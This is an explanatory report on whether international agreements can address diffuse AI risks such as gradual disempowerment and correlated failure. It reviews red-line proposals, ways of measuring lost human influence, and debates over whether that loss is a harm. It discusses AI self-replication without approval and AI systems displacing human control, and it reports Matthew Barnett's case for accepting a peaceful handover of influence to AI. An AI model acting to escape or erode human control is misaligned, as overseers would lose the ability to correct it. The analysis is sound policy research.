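# Whether international agreements can address diffuse structural AI risks

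## The risks in question and what it means for a treaty to address them

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are treaties, declarations and other undertakings in which states accept common limits or duties in how they build and use AI. Most proposals for a binding agreement concern specific dangers, such as a weapon, an attack or a system that escapes its operators. Some researchers worry at least as much about harms that would build up from ordinary decisions, none of which breaks a rule or looks alarming at the time. It is an open question whether governments can usefully negotiate over those harms too, and the answer depends partly on what one expects a treaty to do.

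Two cases show how a diffuse structural risk differs from a risk of misuse. In the first, a person with little training in biology asks an AI model for help with a dangerous pathogen, and the model supplies steps the person could not have worked out alone. This case involves a particular user, a particular model and the company that released it, and if an outbreak follows, it has a date. In the second, a freight company lets an AI system choose its suppliers because the system is faster and cheaper than the purchasing department, and its competitors follow. A bank hands over its lending decisions, a finance ministry has a model draft its regulations, and over some years thousands of other firms and ministries do much the same. Each decision is lawful, and most make good sense for the organisation that takes them. The combined result, which nobody chose, is that people decide far less about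 the economy and the state than they used to.

The pathogen case is an acute risk, meaning a risk of severe harm from an identifiable event, system or use. The spread of delegated decisions is a diffuse structural risk, which arises from many separate, often lawful and useful decisions about AI, with no single act or system as its cause. The two kinds of risk differ in what causes the harm, but not necessarily in how severe or sudden it is, since a diffuse risk can build up over a long time and still end in an abrupt collapse.

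### Where the distinction comes from

In 2019 most writers on AI policy divided its risks into misuse, where somebody uses a system for bad ends, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. They proposed a third category, structural risk, for cases in which a technology changes people's circumstances in ways that push even careful, well-meaning people towards dangerous choices. One of their examples is a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that a car that braked too readily would compare badly with competitors' cars. Better engineers might have helped, as might less pressure to impress a new chief executive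 who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risks from misuse and accidents by how much a change in one person's behaviour would reduce the danger. It could greatly lower the chance of harm from misuse or an accident, but would often leave a structural risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope grew so steep than what set the snow moving. This matters for treaties because, if restraint by one party changes little, the remedy has to change the behaviour of many parties at once.

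Their category of structural risk is wider than the diffuse risks at issue here. Their leading example is nuclear deterrence. AI might help a state find another's hidden missiles and submarines, which would tempt nervous governments to strike early in a crisis. That risk is structural, but it involves a handful of governments and a recognisable military capability, and states have negotiated over such capabilities before. Diffuse structural risks are those that involve thousands of decision-makers, most of whom are not states. The boundary is not sharp. The Uber crash was an identifiable event with competitive pressure behind it, and a later commentary, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, concedes that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries.

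Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applies a similar idea to existential risk, the danger of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could not recover. Much of the debate about this risk assumes a decisive event, typically the act of a single superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions could build up and weaken societies until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In the paper's example, set in 2040, manipulation, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and unemployment have weakened institutions for years when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and distrust prevents governments from responding together. This thought experiment shows that the pathway is coherent but gives no reason to think it is likely.

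Kasirzadeh considers the objection that such a process is too complex to track or predict, and answers that recognising the complexity allows more targeted monitoring, with thresholds and early warning signals. This is reasonable as a research programme, but Kasirzadeh grants that the monitoring needs significant development and leaves where to set the thresholds to other work. A negotiator would need those thresholds or a substitute. Kasirzadeh recommends central control for decisive risks, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

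Two diffuse risks recur in this report. The first, gradual disempowerment, is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human work and decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that these systems serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people, and that this dependence would weaken as machines became more competitive. In the extreme case, humans would be unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

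Correlated failure occurs when many institutions fail at once, or in the same way, because they depend on the same or similar AI systems. Kasirzadeh mentions a software bug in one model that brings down the systems depending on it, and corrupted data that spreads through shared training pipelines. If several hundred hospitals and banks had bought services that run on one model, a single fault could reach all of them on the same afternoon. Such a failure happens at an identifiable time and place, as an acute harm does, but it is diffuse because it originates in hundreds of separate purchases, each of which may have been the best one available.

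### Red lines and the Global Call

The best-developed proposals for an AI treaty use red lines, which are internationally agreed prohibitions on specific AI uses or behaviours. A ban on a use limits those who deploy AI, so a government may not run a social scoring scheme even if the software could do it. A ban on a behaviour limits those who design AI, so a developer must build a model that refuses to help with a biological weapon, no matter who asks or how cleverly. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, written by members of a council on the future of AI, says that a good red line should cover well-defined, measurable behaviour, that violations should be severe and plainly unacceptable, and that the line should hold across places and times.

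The wording of a ban matters a good deal. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, contrasts a ban on "power-seeking" with one on self-replication. An AI system that gathers extra computing power for a harmless task might or might not count as seeking power, whereas copying itself without approval is an identifiable action. Red lines suit conduct that is wrong each time it happens. Letting software pick a supplier is not wrong in itself, and any harm would come from how many organisations do it and how much decision-making they hand over.

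The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has done more than any other campaign to bring red lines to diplomats' attention. Two civil society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage it. It began on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, with the support of more than 200 prominent signatories and 50 organisations. By July 2026 it had the support of more than 300 signatories and 90 organisations. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

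The signatories want governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" red lines, and to have them operating with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The dangers they list include engineered pandemics and mass unemployment. Mass unemployment is a diffuse risk by the definition above, since it would come from a great many hiring decisions. Yet none of the example red lines in the campaign's list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) deals with employment. The examples include bans on giving AI authority to launch nuclear weapons, on systems that help to develop weapons of mass destruction, and on systems that replicate without human authorisation. One entry comes closer to addressing a diffuse harm, as it calls for continuous monitoring of products aimed at children after release, because the harms are cumulative and people may not notice them at once. The organisers do not endorse any particular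 red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

In the same FAQ, they argue that red lines are feasible as the "lowest common denominator" among states, since even rivals share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders. As evidence they cite the nuclear and biological weapons treaties of the Cold War and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol fits less well with the others because ozone loss looks more like a diffuse harm than an acute one. It came from ordinary, lawful products in many countries, although negotiators could at least name the chemicals responsible.

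The deadline was ambitious, and the organisers' plan for the end of 2026 was more modest than the call itself. They sought a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a statement by willing ministers to launch them. Attention has grown. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) counts 128 speeches that raised AI, out of 194 in that September's General Debate, up from five speeches four years earlier. The Security Council also held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. At that meeting the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against any drift "toward global governance", and President Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to the Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General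 Assembly* (2026). On 24 November, five weeks before the campaign's deadline, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Euronews reported in *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

Officials do not always separate the two kinds of risk. *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to verify risks, and that he also warned that AI-driven falsehoods have undermined trust in institutions and weakened social cohesion. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, calling for red lines in a speech about the almost unlimited power that a handful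 of men hold over AI. Concentrated power is a structural concern, and it is not obvious which prohibition would address it.

### Five tests of tractability

Calling a risk grave does not settle whether a treaty can do anything about it. A risk is tractable, in the sense that matters here, if states could agree on an obligation, check that others keep it, and reduce the risk by keeping it. That breaks down into five tests:

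1. Negotiators can specify the harm, or the conduct that leads to it, precisely enough to tell whether it has occurred.
2. States agree that it is a harm, and do not regard it as progress or as a price worth paying.
3. One state's conduct affects others, so that each has a reason to care what the rest do.
4. The parties can check whether the others comply.
5. Keeping the duty would in fact reduce the risk.

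The list draws on several authors, none of whom sets it out in this form. Zwetsloot and Dafoe hold that international norms need a common definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring and the political means to punish violations. The requirement that conduct be measurable comes from the World Economic Forum piece. The test of cross-border effects reflects the usual reason for having a treaty. The test of effectiveness follows from the avalanche comparison, since a duty may change behaviour without changing the structural conditions that create the risk. Punishment has no test of its own because it depends mostly on the parties' power and will, which they would also need to enforce a treaty on an acute risk.

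Acute risks do not easily pass all five. In the pathogen example, states agreed long ago, in the Biological Weapons Convention, that biological weapons are intolerable, and an outbreak will spread beyond the country where it starts. What to prohibit is harder to specify. The World Economic Forum contributors admit that "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is difficult to define, since what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. States also accepted the convention without the kind of body they later created to verify compliance with the ban on chemical weapons. And a duty to build models that refuse such requests would reduce the risk only if it covered nearly every model able to help. It would be unfair to hold diffuse risks to a stricter standard than acute ones.

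The tests also depend on the form of the duty. Governments cannot forbid "loss of influence" as they might forbid AI systems from launching missiles, so a treaty on diffuse risks would probably rely on proxy obligations, which require observable actions meant to reduce a harm that is hard to observe. One example is a rule that a human official must approve certain critical decisions. Proxies can make compliance easier to check but the benefit less certain, because an official who approves everything the software recommends still complies with the rule. States could also adopt a framework convention, which sets general aims and institutions first and leaves specific duties to later protocols. This would let them postpone defining some of the duties, but they might never agree on the protocols.

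### The two positions

The case for limiting a treaty to acute risks combines points from several authors and from recent diplomacy. It starts with the campaign's claim about the lowest common denominator. If rivals can agree only on what they all dread, negotiators should spend their limited time and goodwill there. On this view, diffuse risks look too vague to write down and too contested to condemn. They also arise largely within each country's own economic policy, and an inspector would not know what to look for. The one recent agreement between the two leading AI powers fits this view. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and left anything broader to further talks. A sceptic can accept that gradual disempowerment is a serious danger and still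 prefer to leave it to labour law, competition policy and sector regulators. Supporters of red lines need not go that far, and the essay on the OECD site presents red lines as an incomplete solution and as groundwork for wider cooperation. American hostility to global governance would obstruct an acute-risk treaty as well, so it is weak evidence about which risks to include.

The case for including structural risks in a treaty also combines arguments from several sources. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that when a situation pushes everyone towards risky choices, coordinated change is often the most effective remedy and sometimes the only one. Kulveit and colleagues add that measures to protect human influence would work much less well if only some countries adopted them, because those countries would lose economic weight to the rest. Kasirzadeh warns that separate frameworks for separate kinds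 of risk leave blind spots in which harms can accumulate unnoticed. Advocates of inclusion can then argue that if a treaty listed the unacceptable risks of AI but left these out, it would signal that states accept them. They can also argue that coordination is easiest before economies and ministries come to depend on the systems. But the need for coordination does not show that states can achieve it. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, and write that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

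## Whether gradual disempowerment can be defined and measured

The first test of tractability is whether the harm, or the conduct behind it, can be described precisely. This looks hard for gradual disempowerment, since "loss of human influence" could describe a country run by machines or a family that lets an app plan its holidays. But the argument behind the phrase is more definite, and a statistician or an inspector could observe some of the steps it describes.

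### How people could lose influence without a takeover

In a January 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that large social systems, chiefly the economy, culture and the state, serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying to, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Co-author David Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". A state, for example, needs soldiers who will fight, officials who will carry out orders and citizens who earn enough to pay taxes, so a government that treats its population badly enough weakens itself.

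As AI does more of the work at lower cost, employers and governments would need people less, and the unplanned protection that this need gives people would fade without anyone deciding to abolish it. The deliberate controls would weaken too. Consumers who earn less would have less influence over what companies produce, and voters may keep the vote while ministers rely on software whose reasoning neither they nor the voters can follow. Kulveit and colleagues add that some systems already reward results that are bad for people, and that AI would be more effective at obtaining those rewards. For example, a media company that earns more the longer its users scroll could use AI to keep them scrolling longer.

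Losses in one system then spread to the others, since money buys political influence, laws shape markets, and culture affects what people buy and vote for. Workers who lose income can normally vote for a government that will tax the winners. If the state came to draw most of its revenue from a few AI companies, ministers would have less reason to listen to those workers and more to listen to the companies. The argument ends with all three systems drifting away from human interests together, until people have no real influence left. The conference version of the paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, describes this outcome as an existential risk in its title.

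The claim most open to challenge is that people who are needed less will be served less well. Rich countries spend a great deal on pensioners, who mostly do no paid work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote, and that their children work and pay taxes, so the example shows only that a society can support some people it does not need. Every modern state has needed many of its people, so history cannot settle whether a state that needed hardly any of them would still serve them well.

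The paper also separates relative from absolute disempowerment. Disempowerment is relative when people's share of influence shrinks, though their living standards can hold or rise. It is absolute when people lose the means to secure what they have now, in the worst case food and shelter. For example, if people direct 90 of the 100 units of spending in an economy, and decades later direct 200 of 1,000, they command more than twice as much as before, but their share has fallen from 90% to 20%. This is relative disempowerment. If their 200 units then fell to 50, the disempowerment would be absolute as well.

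Duvenaud thinks relative disempowerment might come first and feel pleasant for a long time. People would enjoy cheap services and luxury apartments while a machine economy grew around them, and the trouble would start only when land or energy ran short. Until then, income statistics and life satisfaction surveys would show only positive results. Governments might also disagree about whether anything bad was happening.

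### What would count as disempowerment

Several authors have since tried to define the concept. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine the future people live in. This definition is sensible but hard to apply, because humanity has no central authority or written list of goals. An inspector could ask a company's board whether it can still change the company's direction, but nobody can answer that question for humanity.

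*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human agency as a number between 0, for no meaningful agency, and 1, for strong and effective influence. The number is shorthand, with no procedure for calculating it, and someone would still have to judge which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. The paper usefully adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. For example, a ministry that lets software draft its regulations but could return to human drafting within a month is observably different from one that has dismissed everyone who knew how to draft, even if "agency" itself cannot be observed.

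The most exact definition covers one person at a time. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), somebody relies on an AI adviser, and an index measures what the reliance has cost:

$$\text{Dis}_t = V^{\text{alone}}_{u_0}(x_0) - \mathbb{E}\left[V^{\text{beh}}_t\right]$$

Here $V^{\text{alone}}$ is how well the person could have done without an adviser, judged by their initial goals ($u_0$). $V^{\text{beh}}$ is the value, by those same goals, of continuing from time $t$ with their current behavior, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the ways the interaction might go. If a person could have reached 60 points alone and can now expect 45, the index is 15, and a helpful adviser lowers it.

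Applying the formula to a country would require a single set of goals for the whole population and an estimate of how that population would have fared without AI, and neither exists. The model also holds the person's goals fixed and leaves for later work the case where the adviser changes those goals. That case is a large part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear for culture.

Looser definitions are easier to use but leave more disagreement unresolved. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, asked about "loss of human agency and autonomy", a heading that covers people who feel disempowered, can no longer shape a fulfilling life or have grown mentally weaker from disuse. One expert commented that such uses of AI had already caused losses of more than $10,000 by 2025. Another cited gradual disempowerment as a reason for putting a 10% probability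 on catastrophe if current practice continued. If a treaty used the same heading, its parties could read it as covering either kind of harm. Narrowing the field has not solved the problem so far. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) considers only military systems and still concludes that the concept needs a formal framework that defines it clearly.

### Indicators and the planned index

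Besides defining gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues proposed measures for researchers to track. These include AI's share of gross domestic product (GDP), the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand the law.

All three measures would take work to compile. National accounts don't record AI earnings separately, so they count them as income of the firm that runs the system. Anyone counting corporate decisions made by AI would need a rule for the common case in which software picks a takeover target and the board approves it with little review. Tax codes were growing longer well before AI could draft them, and an AI system that explains a long law in plain words might help citizens understand it better than they understood a shorter one.

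Even with perfect data, the harder problem of interpreting it would remain. Kulveit and colleagues list two unanswered questions among their research priorities: how to tell helpful assistance from harmful displacement, and at what thresholds or tipping points human influence becomes critically weakened. If a statistical office reported that AI accounted for 12% of GDP, nobody could yet say whether the country was safe, in danger or past the point of no return.

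Some of the team have been planning a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud, who was not doing much of the work himself, told 80,000 Hours that the index was meant to turn the thesis into concrete questions, so that experts and skilled forecasters could register their disagreement without writing their own papers. He called the underlying claims "very vague" because one has to define what it means for a group of people to want something and fail to get it.

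One indicator Duvenaud suggested, a steep fall in sexually transmitted disease, is ambiguous. It might mean that people had become isolated and spent their lives in virtual reality, or that public health had made a breakthrough. Another candidate, the share of GDP that goes to humans, could become useless if human-machine hybrids won a legal fight to be counted as human. Duvenaud also compared humanity to a turkey whose daily meals look like evidence of the farmer's goodwill but are also evidence that the farmer is fattening it for slaughter.

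Progress since then has been slow. A few months after Kulveit and colleagues' paper, one of them wrote a list of research projects in which nearly everything about indicators is still an open question, from which ones to choose to how governments could use them to address the problem rather than just improve the number. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs indexes on the spread of AI, on readiness for artificial general intelligence and on threats to American democracy, but none on disempowerment. A dashboard called *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of how far AI has entered the economy, culture and social life.

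The spread of AI is the easiest thing to count, but it is a poor guide to who is in charge. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of programmers who all use AI to write all of their code. They may have lost control of their work, or they may be getting far more done with as much control as before. The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews or tests of whether people can predict what a system will do. It also suggests checking for rubber-stamping by sending the human overseer some cases that deserve an objection and counting how many get one. This last idea is the most promising because it measures whether a person's approval makes any difference.

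Hardly anyone collects such data. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) bases its theory partly on people's capacity to override automated decisions, but states that its global dataset does not directly measure that capacity. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), a cross-country study of whether AI hollows out public administration, relies on reported AI incidents, the share of workers with AI skills on LinkedIn and a United Nations index of digital government. The study treats the incident counts as a sign of how visible failures are to the public, not how often they happen. None of the three measures records whether an official or a machine made a decision.

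Research on individual users has progressed further. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real chatbot use for "situational disempowerment", which concerns a person's particular interactions with an AI. The paper distinguishes this from the more permanent, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but suggests how the first might contribute to the second. If teams of people and AI outcompeted people working alone, but produced work that reflected human values less well, the effect on individuals could become an effect on the whole economy. The study of conversations cannot confirm this hypothesis.

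### Evidence on work and autonomy

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large international group of experts published in February, is the broadest review of the evidence. It describes real but uneven effects on work. Around 60% of jobs in advanced economies include tasks that general-purpose AI could perform or assist with, but national studies in Denmark and the United States found no relationship between overall employment and an occupation's exposure to AI or use of it.

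The losses appear in particular groups. Several studies found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment has fallen among early-career workers since late 2022, while it has held steady or grown among older workers. On one online platform, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Another study found that freelance demand for writing and translation dropped sharply while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. These studies cover AI systems from 2025 and earlier, so they provide little evidence about the effects of much stronger models. They also concern employment, and people can remain employed while having less and less influence over their society's decisions.

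The report's evidence on autonomy comes closer to measuring influence, but only the influence people have over their own decisions. The report defines autonomy as self-rule, the capacity to set goals that reflect one's own values and act on them. In one clinical study, doctors were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

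Both findings support an early step in the argument, since people who lose skill or stop checking make weaker overseers. But a doctor who has become slightly worse at finding tumours has not lost any say in how the country runs its hospitals. The report addresses this gap between individuals and society in a few sentences. It notes that small losses of autonomy could build up across economic and political systems until they cross some threshold, but that such possibilities "remain highly speculative". It adds that researchers lack methods to detect or measure the combined effect. Researchers also lack a shared definition of autonomy in people's dealings with AI.

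### What a falling labour share would tell an inspector

Official economic statistics are plentiful, and one of them has moved in the direction the argument predicts. In the first quarter of 2026, American employees received 51.0% of gross domestic income, the total income generated by production in the country, according to Daily Tidings' *Oregon Paychecks Fall Behind as U.S. Workers' Share of Economy Nears Lowest Level Since 1929* (2026). Their share was $16.10 trillion out of $31.57 trillion at an annual rate, counting wages, salaries and benefits, including what employers pay into pensions and social insurance. The other 49% went to company profits, the earnings of the self-employed, rent, interest, taxes on production and an allowance for equipment that wears out.

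Employees' share of total income can fall without anyone's pay falling. If their total compensation stayed at $16.10 trillion, 2% growth in total income would lower the share to 50%. Wages and salaries rose from $13.27 trillion in the first quarter to $13.39 trillion in the second.

The long record makes the figure even harder to interpret. In the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Shares of gross domestic income*, the share for 1929 is 49.5%, which is lower than in early 2026 and plainly not the result of AI. It rose to 52.9% by 1932, during the worst years of the Great Depression, because profits fell even faster than pay. An inspector using this series to measure workers' power would have reported that their power was growing while millions of Americans were losing their jobs.

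AI is probably one cause of the recent fall in American workers' share of output. Economists who spoke to S&P Global (2026) pointed to heavy investment in data centres, whose returns go largely to shareholders, and to productivity gains that let firms delay or reduce hiring. Data centres may also lower the share because gross domestic income includes an allowance for worn-out equipment, and computer chips lose their value quickly. Older causes also remain. GDN Online attributes the long decline in the share to forces that include weaker unions and globalisation, both of which began well before people used chatbots at work.

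Even if AI explained the whole drop in the labour share, income would have moved from employees to company owners, who are also people, and some of whom are the same employees through their pension funds. This may well be unjust, and it may concentrate political power in fewer hands, but influence would still be shifting among human beings. The harm that Kulveit and colleagues describe also requires owners to lose control over what their companies do, which income statistics don't measure. The labour share could also stay flat while people lost influence, for instance if banks kept their loan officers on full salary to approve whatever the software recommended. At most, a falling labour share is a sign that production needs less human work. That is an early step in the argument, and the later steps need their own evidence.

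### Whether people would resist

Measurement would matter less if the causes of gradual disempowerment were well established, since governments could then act on them without waiting for the harm to show up in the data. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that they are not. It examines the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, and finds that both treat technology as the main driver of change and society as what it changes. In their feedback loops, every loss makes the next more likely, and nothing counteracts it.

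Jedlička considers this an implausible picture of how societies behave. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and start conflicts, and their beliefs can change events whether or not they are true, as when a rumour of bankruptcy causes a run that ruins a healthy bank. Some people resist a technology simply because they feel that others are pressing it on them, while others grow attached to it. Countries may also adopt AI at different speeds and under different political systems, so a trend towards disempowerment could split into several paths, reverse or stop suddenly. Jedlička suggests that the expectation of very powerful AI might cause the most serious disruption, before the systems arrive.

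This is a fair criticism of the gradual scenarios as forecasts, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. Duvenaud predicts that politicians will promise to keep humans in charge and that competition will leave them too little room to do it. Jedlička can draw on a long history of people shaping technology, but none of it involves a technology that could replace most human work. The same amount of AI in two countries could lead to quite different results, so negotiators would have a weak basis for a single worldwide limit on, say, AI's share of GDP.

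A blunter complaint is that the scenarios are not concrete enough to argue with. Under the list of research projects, one commenter wrote that they could not keep in mind a model of gradual disempowerment that both made sense to them and matched the paper's claims. The commenter had clearly thought about the subject at length, and a diplomat with a week to prepare would probably not do better. The list's author accepts some of the blame, admitting that some readers think the paper is mainly about competition and that its other mechanisms are slightly harder to put into words. The thesis lacks a detailed account of who hands over which decisions, in what order, and why nobody can take them back. Duvenaud said in the interview that he and his co-authors were working on one with another researcher, Gideon Futerman.

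### A vague concept need not mean a vague duty

These difficulties would make a treaty that obliged governments to "preserve human influence" unworkable. No government could tell whether it was complying, and each would decide that it was. But treaties often regulate something narrower than the harm they are meant to prevent. The states that joined the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out a list of chemicals, and they could do so without agreeing on an acceptable number of skin cancers or inventing an index of damage to the atmosphere.

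A treaty on gradual disempowerment could likewise avoid using the term. Its parties might agree, for example, that any agency using AI to prepare decisions on welfare benefits must insert 200 faulty recommendations a year among the real ones and publish how many its officials catch. The count would show whether human review works (say, 190 caught) or is a formality (12 caught). Other duties could be based on indicators that researchers have already suggested, such as a documented procedure for overriding automated decisions or a right to appeal them. States could also require essential services to keep enough trained staff to run without AI for a month, which would directly affect whether people could regain their influence. These duties are clear enough to write down, but verifying that foreign governments carried them out would be a separate problem.

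A clearly defined duty can still fail to reduce the risk. A comment under the forum post on measurement warns that planted errors would catch the failures that testers expect but miss incentives inside an organisation, such as the fear of liability that keeps officials quiet about mistakes they notice. A larger problem is the lack of evidence that the duty would work. By the time governments negotiated over the ozone layer, chemists had worked out how the listed chemicals could destroy it. Nobody has shown to a similar standard that careful human review of welfare decisions would help a population keep its influence over the state. The objection from vagueness is therefore stronger on the fifth test than on the first, because negotiators could specify the conduct but could not be confident that regulating it would reduce the risk.

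The list of research projects similarly describes red tape against gradual disempowerment as "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term". Its short-term value depends on finding barriers that are legible, useful and feasible. By that standard, duties to test and report are a better start than limits on how much AI a country may use. Nobody can yet say where to set such a limit, but a reporting duty needs only an agreed method of counting. It would also begin to produce the figures on human review and override that researchers now lack.

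## Whether governments agree that losing human influence is a harm

States agreed that plague was bad long before they banned biological weapons, but they have no similar agreement about gradual disempowerment. A government can doubt that people are losing influence, accept that they are and see nothing wrong with it, or regret the loss but think the benefits outweigh it. Evidence that settled one of these disagreements might not settle the others.

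### Whether everyone would lose influence

Existing statistics don't show whether human influence as a whole is falling, and Jedlička doubts that societies would let it fall without resisting. There is also a dispute about who would lose influence. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, accepts that wages may disappear but points out that the income would then go to the owners of capital, who are people. Most of the population might lose influence while a small group gained it. The notes also cover the case in which everyone loses influence even though AI systems do what people intend, which their author guesses is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by systems with unintended goals.

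The author finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping or the heads of AI companies would lose control in this way, since they could get truthful advice from AI and would have few other people to coordinate with. Arguing the opposite case as strongly as possible, the author suggests that people might come to prefer AI that flatters them and adopt ideologies that excuse handing over control. The author considers this coherent but still unlikely.

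The leaders who would sign a treaty to preserve human influence may be among the last people to need its protection. A president might believe everything Kulveit and colleagues predict about ordinary citizens losing influence and not feel personally threatened, whereas an engineered disease could infect the president too.

### Barnett's case for accepting a peaceful decline

Some people accept the forecast that humans will lose influence but see no cause for alarm. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, argued this in a January 2025 comment on a forum post by Kulveit and colleagues. Economic growth has often reduced the relative power of particular groups. The industrial revolution did this to the landed aristocracy, and few people now regard that as a tragedy. Barnett argues that this is partly because growth creates new wealth, so individual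 aristocrats could live as well as before while their class lost its dominance. The other reason he gives is that industry made most other people better off, and their lives mattered too.

Barnett then compares humanity to the aristocrats. He argues that AI systems with their own goals could trade with people to the benefit of both. Some of those systems might also be moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake, and Barnett sees no good reason to rank biological minds above silicon ones. He likens advanced AI to children, who grow up and pursue goals their parents may not share. His argument covers only peaceful and lawful change.

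In an April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett argues that AI could also benefit people now alive by speeding up medical research. He would not accept a cure for ageing that raised the probability of human extinction by about 40 percentage points. In a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he also objected that "disempowerment" is too vague, since it could describe a world in which humans receive less than 1% of all income but live very well. Kulveit and colleagues would call even that outcome an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct resources to ends they had chosen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts lost influence as an existential harm only if it is extensive and permanent.

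In a negotiation, the claim that people would go on living well matters more than the moral status of AI, because governments answer to people. In a reply to the same forum post, Ian Turner asked what humans could offer in trade once machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that humans could live off their property, as retirees live on savings and pensions. He argued that the law protects retirees even though the rest of society could easily overpower them. Turner doubted that human laws would bind far more intelligent systems, and asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal mechanism to keep people out of their habitats.

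Turner also suspected that AI systems would earn better returns on capital than people and eventually own all of it. Suppose people own 90% of capital and AI systems 10%, and that human holdings grow by 3% a year and AI holdings by 6%. After 77 years, AI systems would own more than half. Human holdings would also have grown almost tenfold, so Barnett could cite the same numbers as good news.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) uses the story of the aristocracy as a warning against assuming that people would stay in charge because they own the capital. Landowners entered the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and control of politics, but the new fortunes came from factories and railways, and most of the growth went to newcomers who understood those businesses. The essay adds that shareholders usually have little control over managers, and would have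 less over AI managers that worked faster and knew more. It still predicts that people would live much better during the transition, which could last decades or centuries.

Duvenaud used the same analogy in the interview with Wiblin, adding that kings began with absolute power and ended as figureheads. As he understands it, the English aristocrats became slightly poorer in absolute terms. If so, their decline was slow and comfortable. In the mid-nineteenth century a few thousand families still owned more than half of Britain's cultivated land, and landowners dominated Parliament for most of that century.

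The analogy is weakest where Barnett's conclusion most depends on it. Aristocrats lost power to other human beings, who needed the same food and air and lived under the same laws, whereas AI systems might compete with people for land and energy. Duvenaud imagines a future in which an acre set aside for one human family looks like a criminal waste of resources that could support millions of digital minds, though he concedes he has no decisive argument against people living off a small share of the proceeds forever. Also, most people who approve of the aristocracy's decline belong to the groups that gained from it, whereas in Barnett's version the governments at the negotiating table represent the aristocrats.

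Duvenaud thinks people need not settle the moral status of AI in advance. If they stay in control and conclude that a future run by AI would be wonderful, they can choose it then. Wiblin replied that the preferences of conscious machines might matter whether or not any human endorsed them. In Barnett's thread, a commenter similarly argued for delay because the changes would be irreversible, and Barnett asked whether such caution would also have justified delaying the industrial revolution. Keeping the option open is the better policy if a mistake would be permanent, but it delays medical advances.

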